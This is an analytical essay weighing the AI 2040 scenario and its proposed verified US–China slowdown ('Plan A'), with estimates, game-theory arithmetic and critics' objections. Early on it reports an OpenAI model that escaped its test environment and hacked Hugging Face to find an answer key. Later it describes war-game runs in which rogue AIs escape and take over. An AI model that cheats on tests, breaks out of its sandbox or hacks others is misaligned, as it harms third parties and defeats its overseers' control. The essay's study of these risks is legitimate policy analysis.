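METR's findings test the premise that AI can substantially accelerate AI research before it can do the research alone, but not yet the premise that the acceleration will feed on itself until AI reaches superintelligence about a year later. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though it assumes that each gain in ability keeps bringing a further gain in speed. AI still needs human help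 to make the most important contributions to training new models. The index also covers tasks with clear answers, and AI's performance on these may be easier to improve than its judgement about what to research.

There is some early evidence on loss of control. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, while looking for an answer key. Kokotajlo sees this as several known dangers combining in a real event. The incident makes the scenario's claims about AI hacking more credible, but cheating on a test is far from hiding goals for years to take power. Nothing has tested whether governments would hand their defences to such an AI, or whether Buterin's defenders could stop it.

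Evidence for the premise can grow while the immediate danger stays small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

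## AI 2040: would the actors take these steps?

In *AI 2027*, companies and governments mostly do what competition pushes them to do. A writer who wants a better ending has to make somebody act differently and explain why. In 2022 and 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder Open Philanthropy, approached this problem with *nearcasts*, which assume that *transformative AI*, meaning AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology, arrives in a world otherwise much like today's.

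The name comes from *nowcasting*, such as saying who would win an election held today, which is easier than predicting who will win the real one. A nearcaster can likewise work with the companies, laws and habits that already exist. Karnofsky also thought that advance thinking would help most if transformative AI came soon, because the premise would then be roughly right and people would have little time to react.

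### Magma, and success by luck

Karnofsky's nearcasts concern a fictional company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within a year. They can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a competitor releasing a similar but more dangerous one. In two of the stories, humanity avoids catastrophe, but only because Magma and an organisation that monitors safety standards make many good choices.

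Those choices are stipulated actions, and the premise of 6 to 24 months now looks doubtful. Karnofsky thought Magma could have this time if it had a large lead or if its rivals were equally careful. The AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* put the leading company's real-world lead at two months or less, so the time would depend on rivals being equally careful.

In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky dropped the good choices. He assumed that the field working on AI takeover would hardly grow and would make no surprising discoveries. He still put the chance of avoiding a takeover above 10%, for these reasons:

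- AI of roughly human ability may turn out to be easy to align, though it may also be fiendishly hard.
- If it is cheap to align, most such AIs will be aligned, and they will greatly outnumber the others.
- Aligned AIs could do safety research, repair security flaws or produce a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act.
- With those advantages, people and aligned AIs could keep misaligned AI rare.

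The technical measures he had in mind, such as training AIs to find faults in other AIs, need luck but not a breakthrough. He thought most successful human projects look like a disaster from close up, and he compared the effort to a bed net full of holes, which may still keep out malaria.

Karnofsky discussed three ways this could fail. AI might become far more capable than its supervisors too quickly, it might develop ambitious goals of its own before it reached human level, or a few misaligned AIs might do irreparable damage. He thought each was less than 50% likely. If each had a 40% chance and they were independent, the chance of avoiding all three would be 0.6³, or about 22%. That is consistent with his claim of "above 10%", but it leaves a chance of about 78% that at least one of them happens.

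The main objection to nearcasting is that its starting premise, a world still much like today's, may be wrong. *The first type of transformative AI* argues that earlier AI systems may already have transformed the world by the time the most dangerous ones arrive. Governments might then have far more political will than they do now, or be far less able to cope, and plans made for a normal world could be almost worthless. Karnofsky partly agreed. If the world were still normal a year before transformative AI, the change would have to be very sudden, and he expected it to be more gradual than that.

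Events in 2026 support the objection. According to Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, the Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to ordering a stop to the deployment of a Claude model because it feared users could get around the model's safeguards. A nearcaster in 2022 had no reason to expect this of an American government. Nearcasts are still useful, but they go out of date quickly and need frequent rewriting.

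### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025, while preparing its next scenario, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project proposed a test for policy ideas. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in *equilibrium*, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces.

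The group lists six weaknesses that this can reveal:

| Weakness | Example of a proposal | Problem that appears in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Fine words with no content | Democratic, multinational development of AGI | Nobody has worked out what this would look like |
| A bad analogy | Retrain workers, as after earlier inventions | AGI can soon do the new jobs too |
| Unexamined consequences | Beat China to AGI | Nobody knows what to do with a one-year lead |
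| Actors who ignore their incentives | An international safety agreement | Countries that wanted to race look for ways out |
| Parts that don't fit together | A US–China pause | Neither country can check on the other |
| A solution to the wrong problem | Make AI companies liable for harm | A company racing a close Chinese rival still loses control of its AI |

The example of the pause came from the group's own draft, in which the writers wanted the United States and China to stop before either had a superhuman coder. Then they noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without ways to verify it, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, which also changed what they thought governments should do now.

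A simple game shows why verification matters so much to the equilibrium. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause is worth 10 to each country if both keep it. A country that cheats gets 15 if nobody notices and 2 if the other finds out and resumes the race. If the chance of discovery is q, cheating is worth

15 × (1 − q) + 2 × q = 15 − 13q

Cheating is worth 13.7 if q is 10%, but only 4.6 if q is 80%. Keeping the pause becomes the better choice once q passes 5/13, or about 38%. At 10%, both countries will be tempted to cheat, so a story in which they don't needs some other explanation.

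Adding the crash programme makes the later step more plausible but an earlier one less so, because someone now has to pay for inspection devices before any country has agreed to use them. The cost may not be a great obstacle, since Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars. He also told 80,000 Hours that a deal could begin without any new devices if each country sent people to the other's data centres to confirm by hand that the chips were cold and switched off. That would be easy to check but very expensive, since the chips would earn nothing in the meantime.

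Passing the test doesn't show that a proposal is good. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A blueprint helps the client reject bad bids, but it isn't a reason to accept the first bid that has one. For almost any policy, a determined writer can also find a world where it works, so the group suggests starting from the future one expects by default and asking how much it had to change before the policy made a difference. By that standard, *AI 2040* has to depart a good deal from the default picture of American politics.

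### The route to the 2029 deal

*AI 2040* begins with AI that is only somewhat better than today's. In 2027 AI agents still need people to manage them, and Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little, according to a summary by the company SmarterX. By 2028 most white-collar professionals spend much of their time managing AI agents. The data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. After several frightening demonstrations of what AI can do, officials conclude that they are losing control of events.

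The next president has five main options:

- Plan D is to let the companies race.
- Plan C is to spend a few months of America's lead on safety, but no more than it can afford without falling behind China.
- Plan B adds attempts to hold China back, possibly including sabotage.
- Plan S is to shut AI development down.
- Plan A is a slowdown that the United States and China can both verify.

AI 2040 also includes short stories for Plans B, C and D, in which talks with China fail because the United States won't let China verify US compliance. In the main story, the United States allows this, and the two countries begin Plan A in 2029. They stop all new training for about six months while they modify existing data centres so that these can serve customers but not train large models. They declare where their chips are and open their research to each other and the public. Each country must build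 new data centres so that the other can disable them if the deal collapses. Other countries join over the next year or two.

| Step | Why it happens in the story |
|---|---|
| AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 election | Forecast, based on AI's growing effect on jobs and wealth |
| Washington funds verification early | Stipulated |
| The president offers China a deal with inspections on both sides | Stipulated |
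| China accepts | Argued: it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie |
| American companies slow down and publish their research | Stipulated, as part of the policy |
| Other countries join and host data centres | Argued: they get money, access to AI and some influence over it |

Kokotajlo admits that some details mix recommendation with prediction. For example, the story has a "citizens' dividend" that pays Americans more than foreigners. He recommends the dividend, but the unequal payments are a guess at what American politicians would do. When 80,000 Hours asked which part of the plan was least likely, he chose publishing all research, ahead of the deal with China and the slowdown.

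### China's reasons to accept

AI 2040 argues for China's acceptance more carefully than for any other political step, but it bases the argument on China's position rather than on what Chinese leaders now seem to believe. Kokotajlo thinks they probably expect time to be on their side and don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. He doesn't expect them to want a deal as long as they believe both things. Since an enforced tie appeals only to a country that expects to lose, the scenario depends on Chinese leaders concluding by 2029 that they can't catch up, or that AI is too dangerous to race for.

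The actors may take these steps. China has far less computing power than the United States, and further incidents like the Hugging Face hack would make loss of control harder to dismiss. But Friedman objects, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that *AI 2040* treats disagreement with its view of the danger as a lack of information. Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under the Communist Party's control to stronger AI that foreigners may inspect.

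The record of official talks suggests that China has specifically wanted export controls on chips lifted. At the first US–China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who hoped to end the controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A Chinese government with the same priorities might accept a deal to get the chips, without changing its mind about superintelligence. That motive would also make the deal harder to sell in Washington.

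Some American hawks think China would gladly accept. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it plans to cheat while the United States obeys its own laws. The AI Futures Project answers that a secret project would progress much more slowly than the open ones because it would have so few chips. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that inspectors would know of roughly 98.5% of existing chips.

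A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China would gain from slowing America down even if its own secret project failed. In the game above, this raises the payoff from getting caught. If that payoff rises from 2 to 8, cheating is worth 15 − 7q. Verification could still deter cheating, but the chance of discovery, q, would have to exceed 71% instead of 38%. The argument is weaker if the deal also slows China's main AI companies, as the plan intends, because China then loses from the delay too.

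Even an honest Chinese government might be unable to prove its good faith. Export controls have encouraged smuggling, and Beijing may not know where all the smuggled chips are. American negotiators would suspect that the missing chips were in a secret data centre. Kokotajlo therefore favours either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

### America's reasons to offer

Kokotajlo leaned towards the United States when asked which country is less likely to want a deal, because people in the leading country can tell themselves that things are going well. Some leading American companies encourage this view. Anthropic argued in 2026 that the outcome depends partly on where the most capable AI is built first, and that democracies should have responsibility for it. Companies that dislike regulation have also found the race with China a convenient argument against it. Transformer's *How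 Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead.

Friedman's strongest point is that Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Suppose China would accept only a deal that cut America's lead to six months or less, while the United States insisted on keeping at least nine. No inspection device could produce an agreement, because no lead would satisfy both. The two sides could still agree if fear made each settle for less.

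*AI 2040* deliberately leaves much of the bargaining open. In a reply to the critical post *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of its writers said that countries would have to handle most disputes case by case, and that even a loosely structured deal with open research would improve on the present. Kokotajlo also invites people who find the terms too generous to propose harsher ones. That is reasonable for a recommendation, but as an account of how the deal comes about, *AI 2040* omits the part on which the two governments are most likely to disagree.

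Kokotajlo thinks almost everyone has a selfish reason to support Plan A, even people who aren't worried about AI escaping control. Ordinary Americans should fear that whoever commands a superintelligence could end democracy, foreigners should fear American domination, and everybody should fear a war. He admits that the hardest people to persuade are presidents and heads of AI companies, who may hope to take control themselves. But the president has to propose the deal and the companies have to carry it out, so the scenario assumes the most about the actors whose selfish reason to support it is most doubtful.

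#### Leaders who ignore their country's interest

A commenter on the scenario scrutiny proposal rejected the equilibrium test for leaders like Donald Trump. The commenter thought Trump's tariffs and export policies follow ego or whim more than national interest, and that a public insult from Xi Jinping could change American AI policy without changing the country's incentives.

The test allows irrational actors if the writer explains why they depart from their interests, but *AI 2040* makes limited use of them. Kokotajlo says he can't predict which AI issues politicians will care about, and that hardly anyone foresaw the public anger over data centres' use of water. So he works out what would be in people's interest and depicts them discussing that. This is a sensible way to find good policies, but it probably makes the story's politics more orderly than real politics.

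Kokotajlo replies that governments can also surprise people in a helpful direction. His examples include the Trump administration's reversal on AI regulation and the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was out of the question until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. If leaders are erratic, one should be less sure of any prediction about a deal, including the prediction that there won't be one.

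It would help if AI 2040 specified what kind of president could make a deal on AI with China. A reader of Astral Codex Ten thought it would take a right-wing president, just as only Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could have opened relations with China. It is easier to imagine a politician whom nobody suspects of weakness towards China, and who sees a personal advantage in a historic agreement, than one who is simply wise.

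### About 100 role-playing exercises

Role-playing can test such steps better than a single writer can, because each player looks after one actor's interests and nobody controls the plot. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 exercises in which players represent governments, AI companies and the AIs themselves. Most begin a few months before AI can automate AI research and cover about a year in six or seven turns. Kokotajlo asks players to do what their actor realistically would.

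In the usual game, the United States and China race, the American companies race each other, and the president struggles with the companies for power. The public is angry but rarely achieves much. By the end, people have put superintelligent AIs in charge of so much that the AIs could easily take over. Whether they do depends on whether the person playing them has decided that they are aligned. In one game, the AIs at several companies warned that they might not be able to align their successors and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster.

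In a fair number of games, though not most, the United States and China changed course and agreed to shut down their data centres after a shock such as an AI escaping, but usually too late. About four games ended in nearly the same position. A rogue AI's escape had led to an international agreement covering most of the world's chips, but the AI was still moving between stolen computers, and one or both powers had a small secret project.

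These results show that a radical deal isn't absurd, since players who started with no plan to cooperate still reached one. But they needed a disaster first, which counts against the part of *AI 2040* where the president acts before one.

About ten other exercises began after the United States and China had informally agreed to try something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but they can't show whether the two countries would agree, because they assumed it. They are more useful for finding out how a deal could fail. In roughly two of them, the countries restricted computing power without opening up their research. Safety research made little progress, a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

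Kokotajlo gave these approximate numbers from memory in an interview. Four in 100 would be consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 10% even if the games were a fair sample, which they almost certainly aren't. The same group designed all of them and used some to write *AI 2027*, so it is unsurprising that many turned out like it. Someone playing the president also has no voters, donors or party to answer to.

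### Congress, courts and the companies

Friedman finds the American side of the story far too simple. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres. Congress controls spending, courts would hear the companies' complaints, states influence energy and construction, and formal treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In Friedman's view, the plan gives each country the other's strengths, with America suddenly directing its industry as China does and China becoming as open to auditors as America.

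The deal would also have to outlast the leaders who sign it. It begins in 2029 and runs for about a decade, so it spans the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. In some of the exercises, a new administration abandoned the limits. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility.

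In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the reader who asked why Washington doesn't simply take over the AI companies gave more specific reasons than their unpopularity. The Defense Production Act gives the government broad powers over industry in the name of national security, and there are precedents for nationalisation. The reader argued that candidates competing to sound toughest on AI would be drawn to nationalisation as the simplest answer, and that Prohibition showed the country is capable of drastic measures. The reader also doubted that a government could believe in superintelligence enough to make a deal with China and still leave it in private hands.

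Kokotajlo's general reply to such ideas is that power over AI should be spread widely. Plan A therefore keeps several competing companies in several countries, with each government regulating its own. This explains why he would advise against a takeover, but a president might attempt one anyway. A struggle between the president and the companies keeps appearing in the exercises, which suggests that a takeover deserves its own branch.

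A takeover wouldn't necessarily prevent a deal. A president who owned the laboratories could order them to stop without waiting for Congress to regulate them, and Chinese negotiators would have only one party to deal with. A takeover would do more damage to the plan's later stages, which rely on competition to keep any one person from controlling the best AI.

### Regulating at home first

Within weeks of publishing *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo said he wished the scenario had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to match it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that domestic issues might drive AI policy more than the race with China does. Kokotajlo agreed that the scenario was too quick to accept a common assumption in Washington, that America can't regulate AI until China does the same. Many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries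 do.

He thinks this is more plausible and a better strategy. China would have more reason to take an American offer seriously if the United States had already made some of the sacrifices. It would also save time. Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of all AI research is the end of 2028, but the deal in the story starts in 2029, so by his own forecast the plan has about an even chance of starting too late.

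He mainly suggests limiting how AI companies use their computing power. He estimates that they use about half of it for research and training. A rule could require them to use 80% to serve customers and leave 20% for research, and the government could check this without knowing much about the research. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%.

That guess fits Cotra's simple model, in which progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power. Cutting research computing from 50% to 20% of the total leaves 40% of the original amount. If the amount of work stays the same, the new speed is

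√0.4 ≈ 0.63

which is 37% slower. If AI does much of the research, the work also needs computing power, and the slowdown would be larger, up to 60% if both fell in proportion.

Kokotajlo expects that China would gain only a little ground if the United States slowed its own companies first, because Chinese companies copy many of their ideas from American ones and so would slow down too. This is plausible while China remains behind, but it would stop being true if Chinese companies caught up and had to find the next ideas themselves. Starting at home has the advantage of needing no agreement from Beijing, though it still requires an American government willing to restrain its most valuable companies.

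The AI Futures Project developed the idea in August 2026, in response to an open letter. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI research, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*. The letter called for an international effort, but the group's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposes domestic rules. It defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed. The group thinks the government could already require this with almost no preparation.

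### What companies and Congress had proposed by December 2026

Some of the pressure for a slowdown has come from people whom the story's president has to overrule. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text.

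Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. This raises the verification problem again, since rivals will hesitate to hold back if a company can make its model look weaker than it is with little chance of being caught.

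Two years before the 2028 election, the two companies are willing to discuss limits, which makes one of the stipulated steps easier to believe. But they have given up little so far, and a company may want limits that suit it. The federal framework OpenAI proposed earlier in 2026 would have the government measure how far AI is improving itself, but it would also stop states from passing their own AI laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

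Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What it would add | Compared with *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | The shared powers above, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger than the story's AI Transparency Act, because a regulator could block dangerous models, but no general slowdown |
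| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Controls release more than the research inside companies |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast AI abilities grow | Closest to regulating at home first |

The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, about six months before Kokotajlo's median date for automated AI research. If it passed a year later, they would start about six months after that date.

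None of these proposals would let the United States check what China is doing. Fist and colleagues recommend using the official US–China talks on AI to prepare for such checks. This would require much less of both governments than Plan A does, because they could develop inspection methods together before either had decided to slow down.

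## AI 2040: weighing an unlikely plan by what it would change

The AI Futures Project recommends a plan that its writers think will probably not happen. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Kokotajlo's defence that it is good to recommend what would help, even if the audience probably won't listen. That justifies publishing the plan, but it is harder to say whether anyone should spend years campaigning for it, because the same people could work on a less ambitious plan with better odds.

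Lifland compared the plans in a supplement to the scenario. For each one he estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. Hamamoto reports these figures:

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Time from automated coder to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slowdown verified by the US and China | 3–15% | 6 years | 72% | 42% |
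| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 8–15% | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through US regulation | 8–25% | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 1 year | 25% | 10% |

The ranges in the second column cover five of the six writers, all of whom think Plan D is the most likely. The other columns are Lifland's medians, assuming somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. He isn't at all confident in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Plan S, a halt to AI development, has no row because its odds are part of an "other" category and the comparison gives no outcome estimates for it.

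80,000 Hours gives odds of 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", and that looser wording may explain why they are higher.

The 42% is the chance of a great future *if* somebody attempts Plan A. Hamamoto's article originally presented it as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success, and he later corrected the error. Multiplying the 42% by the 3–15% chance that Plan A happens gives only about a 1% to 6% chance that it happens and leads to a great future. The 42% is well below the 72% because people could keep control of AI and still end up with a dictatorship or a world war.

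### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose a campaign makes Plan A one percentage point more likely and the race one point less likely. By Lifland's figures, the overall chance of avoiding takeover rises by

0.01 × (72 − 25) = 0.47 percentage points

Moving the same point of probability from the race to Plan C adds 0.01 × (40 − 25), or 0.15 points. That is about a third of the 0.47 points gained by moving it to Plan A, so a year of work on Plan A does as much good as a year on Plan C if it shifts about a third as much probability. The ratio is almost the same for the chance of a great future (0.10 to 0.32).

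Raising Plan A's chance by one percentage point is worth 0.47 whether the plan starts at 3% or 15%, but the starting chance may affect how hard that point is to gain. Suppose a campaign can raise any plan's chance by a tenth of its present value. If Plan C starts at 15%, the campaign adds 1.5 points, worth about 0.23. Plan A would have to start at about 4.8% for the same campaign to do as much good. The writers' estimates for Plan A fall on both sides of that figure, so under this rule some of them should campaign for Plan A and others for Plan C. The rule is a guess, but apparently no one has a better one.

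Some work would help more than one plan. Kokotajlo now favours starting with American regulation, which is close to Plan C+. If a campaign for such rules moved two points from the race to Plan C+ and, by making an American offer more credible to China, another half a point to Plan A, it would add

2 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.64 percentage points

A campaign for Plan A alone would have to shift about 1.4 points to match that. This is a good reason to begin with steps that are useful under several plans, such as tracking chips.

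### How far the writers disagree

The six writers' estimates differ most for the plans in which people do the least. If there is a race, Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding takeover and Greenblatt gives 55%. For the version of Plan C told in *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen give about 30%, Lifland and Romeo Dean about 50%, Brendan Halstead about two-thirds, and Greenblatt about 80%. Their estimates for Plan A range only from 70% to 81%.

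| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding takeover under Plan A | 70–81% | 72% | 70–81% |
| Under Plan C | about 30% | 40% | about 80% |
| Under Plan D | 10% | 25% | 55% |
| Gain from moving one point from D to A | 0.60–0.71 | 0.47 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Gain from moving one point from D to C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

All three rank the race last. For Kokotajlo and Lifland, a point for Plan A is worth about three times as much as a point for Plan C. For Greenblatt, a point for Plan C is worth about as much as one for Plan A, or more, and Plan C is also more likely to happen. His column is approximate because the story doesn't define Plan C quite the same way as Lifland's comparison does. Still, it suggests that someone can agree with the others about how good Plan A would be and have little reason to prefer it to a modest slowdown.

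Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that even Plan A carries roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. That is a little lower than every writer's estimate of the chance of takeover under Plan A, perhaps because a takeover needn't be a total catastrophe.

### Making a plan likelier or making it work better

Greenblatt had published his own comparison before *AI 2040*. Greenblatt (2025) described five plans, which differ in how much time and effort go into safety:

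- Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years for a slow, controlled takeoff.
- Plan B has one to three years of lead time, secured by the US government.
- Plan C has a leading company that spends a lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment.
- Plan D has a small team inside a company, with limited computing power and little support from its leaders.
- Plan E has almost nobody working on the problem.

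Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The 7% is much lower than the 19–30% he and his co-writers gave Plan A in 2026. He may have become more worried, but the plans also differ. Lifland's medians, at least, allow for clumsy attempts at Plan A, while Greenblatt's definition includes a full decade of careful work. Greenblatt's estimate for Plan E leaves a 25% chance of avoiding takeover. Lifland gives the race the same chance, although companies in the race devote at least 1% of their resources to safety.

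Greenblatt thought that most effort should go into Plans C and D. This can be consistent with recommending Plan A a year later, because the two recommendations can answer different questions. One can raise the overall chance of avoiding takeover by making a good plan more likely to happen or by making some plan work better. Suppose the race has a 30% chance of happening. Safety research that raises the chance of surviving it from 25% to 26% adds 0.30 percentage points to the overall chance. The same one-point improvement to Plan A, which has a 9% chance of happening, adds only 0.09. So a plan's low odds are a strong reason not to spend years refining its details, but a much weaker reason not to campaign for it. An engineer at an AI company might sensibly prepare for Plan D while a lobbyist works on Plan A.

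The exception is a detail that makes people more willing to adopt the plan. For example, a cheap device that lets China check American data centres would improve Plan A and make its adoption more likely.

### The kind of government that would choose Plan A

The 0.47 assumes, probably wrongly, that the worlds with Plan A and with a race are otherwise alike. A government able to negotiate, verify and keep such a deal is likely to be better than most at handling AI in general. Some of the safety in the scenario comes from what Astral Codex Ten calls America's "extra foresight and determination".

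An invented example reproduces Lifland's figures exactly. In it, governments are either careful or careless, and 90% of those that adopt Plan A are careful, compared with 10% of those that race.

| Chance of avoiding takeover | Careful government | Careless government | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Plan A | 75% | 45% | 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 45 = 72% |
| With a race | 52% | 22% | 0.1 × 52 + 0.9 × 22 = 25% |

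The averages differ by 47 points, but the plan adds only 23 points for either kind of government. The rest of the gap exists because careful governments are more likely to adopt it. If a campaign persuades a careless government to sign but leaves it careless, each percentage point of probability is worth 0.23 points, about half of what the simple calculation gave. If the campaign makes the government careful, and it then chooses Plan A, each is worth 0.53 points. The value of a campaign therefore depends on how it succeeds, which a table of plans can't show.

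Lifland's figures for Plan C seem to have the same problem. Compared with the race, Plan C lengthens the dangerous period by only about five weeks but raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 15 points. A company can do more in those weeks if it devotes a lot of resources to safety, and in the story the companies offer 20% of their computing power. But some of the 15 points may reflect that a company willing to pause is also more careful in general.

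The bias would run in the opposite direction if governments agreed to Plan A only after a disaster, or because AI had turned out to be very hard to align. This second effect is probably not larger than the first, since carrying out the deal takes so much competence, but nobody has estimated either effect.

The meaning of "given Plan A" is also unclear. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the scenario has no procedures for making decisions once the deal is running, so a forecaster who imagines wise regulators and one who imagines a deadlocked committee will give different answers to what looks like the same question.

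The gap comes from how much safety work each path allows. Lifland expects Plan A to allow about a million years of work by safety researchers before AI could take over, compared with 200 in a race, and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety. These increases would very likely help, but how much depends on whether more work can solve alignment. Kokotajlo isn't sure that even a decade would be enough. He thinks it might be if a billion human-level AIs, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, helped honestly with the research.

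### If the deal breaks down

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a failed deal could be worse than no deal. "Dry tinder" is the computing power and software that build up while the deal holds. During the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would have enough of both to start an intelligence explosion. One secret project could then reach superintelligence within a week, and anyone who feared this would be tempted to go first.

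Lifland puts the chance that an international deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years at roughly 35–40%. Suppose Plan A has a 60% chance of holding, and the chance of avoiding takeover is 90% if it holds and 45% if it fails. These numbers are chosen so that the overall chance of avoiding takeover matches his 72%.

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 45 = 72%

If dry tinder cuts the 45% to 15%, the total falls to 60%. If a failed deal always ended in takeover, the total would still be 54%, more than twice the 25% Lifland gives the race. Greenblatt gives the race 55%, so for him a deal with that risk would be slightly worse than no deal. Forethought likewise says that the extra danger is a small drawback for someone who is already very pessimistic about the default path.

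Because each country could disable the other's new data centres, a collapse of the deal should leave the world with roughly the computing power it had before. Nobody can take back published algorithms, so the plan also tries to slow progress in algorithms.

### Slowing down or stopping

Some of the plan's critics want to stop AI development instead. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance at 98% that further steps by the AI companies will end in extinction or the loss of any real human control. The commenter objected mainly to publishing research, because control over giant data centres would no longer help if somebody published an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted legal restrictions on sharing such ideas, like those the United States has long had for nuclear weapons.

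Kokotajlo replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, though he was open to them if the political will appeared. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. Neither reply removes the original danger, but the second shows that secrecy would make a deal harder to enforce.

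The writers are sympathetic to a halt. Kokotajlo wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". It is simpler and harder to get wrong because regulators don't have to judge which training runs are safe. They still prefer Plan A because they expect any deal to end eventually. In Plan A, people would use the time to study more capable AIs and get help from them, so they would know more when the race resumed. *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, quotes their rule of preferring Plan S insofar as the deal is stable and more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety.

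Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 95% if a halt lasts and 30% if it collapses into a new race. The halt is then better than Plan A's 72% if its chance of collapse is below about 35%. That is close to Lifland's own estimate for the first five years, although about half of his figure is for deals that survive in a weakened form. He suspects that a halt would break down more easily than Plan A, because better AI could help keep a deal stable. On these numbers, Plan A and Plan S are nearly equal, and both look much better than a race.

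Past deals give only modest encouragement about how long a new one would last. Hamamoto notes Scott Alexander's examples of the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last of them expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Alexander concludes that the biggest risk in Plan A is moving so slowly that the deal falls apart first.

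### Growth of 50% in a year

In *AI 2040*, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario could include such growth. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), he thinks the economic argument is weak even for readers who accept the technological one. He notes that even 50% growth over five years, or about 8.4% a year, would be extraordinary for a rich country. The economists in the 2026 survey expected far less than that, even with rapid progress in AI.

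The writers say they are unsure of the numbers but confident that AI will transform the economy. In a comment on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of them argues that growth will be very fast once AI can run the whole supply chain for robots and chips without people. That may be right, but the dispute then becomes whether AI will be able to do this by 2032, and whether anyone will let it.

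Pethokoukis begins with the courtroom doctrine that a witness who lies about one thing may be disbelieved about everything, and wonders whether there should be a variant of it. A better test for a scenario is to ask what depends on the doubtful claim. Without explosive growth, there would be far too little money for the story's citizens' dividend, which starts at $45,000 per American adult in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035. Other countries would also have less reason to join, since part of the attraction is a share of the wealth.

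Inspectors could still count chips in an economy growing at 3%. Slower growth would leave less computing power for safety research, but also less for rapid AI development if the deal collapsed. So Pethokoukis's objection seriously weakens the picture of life after the deal, but weakens the case for making one much less.

### Krier's leveraged bet

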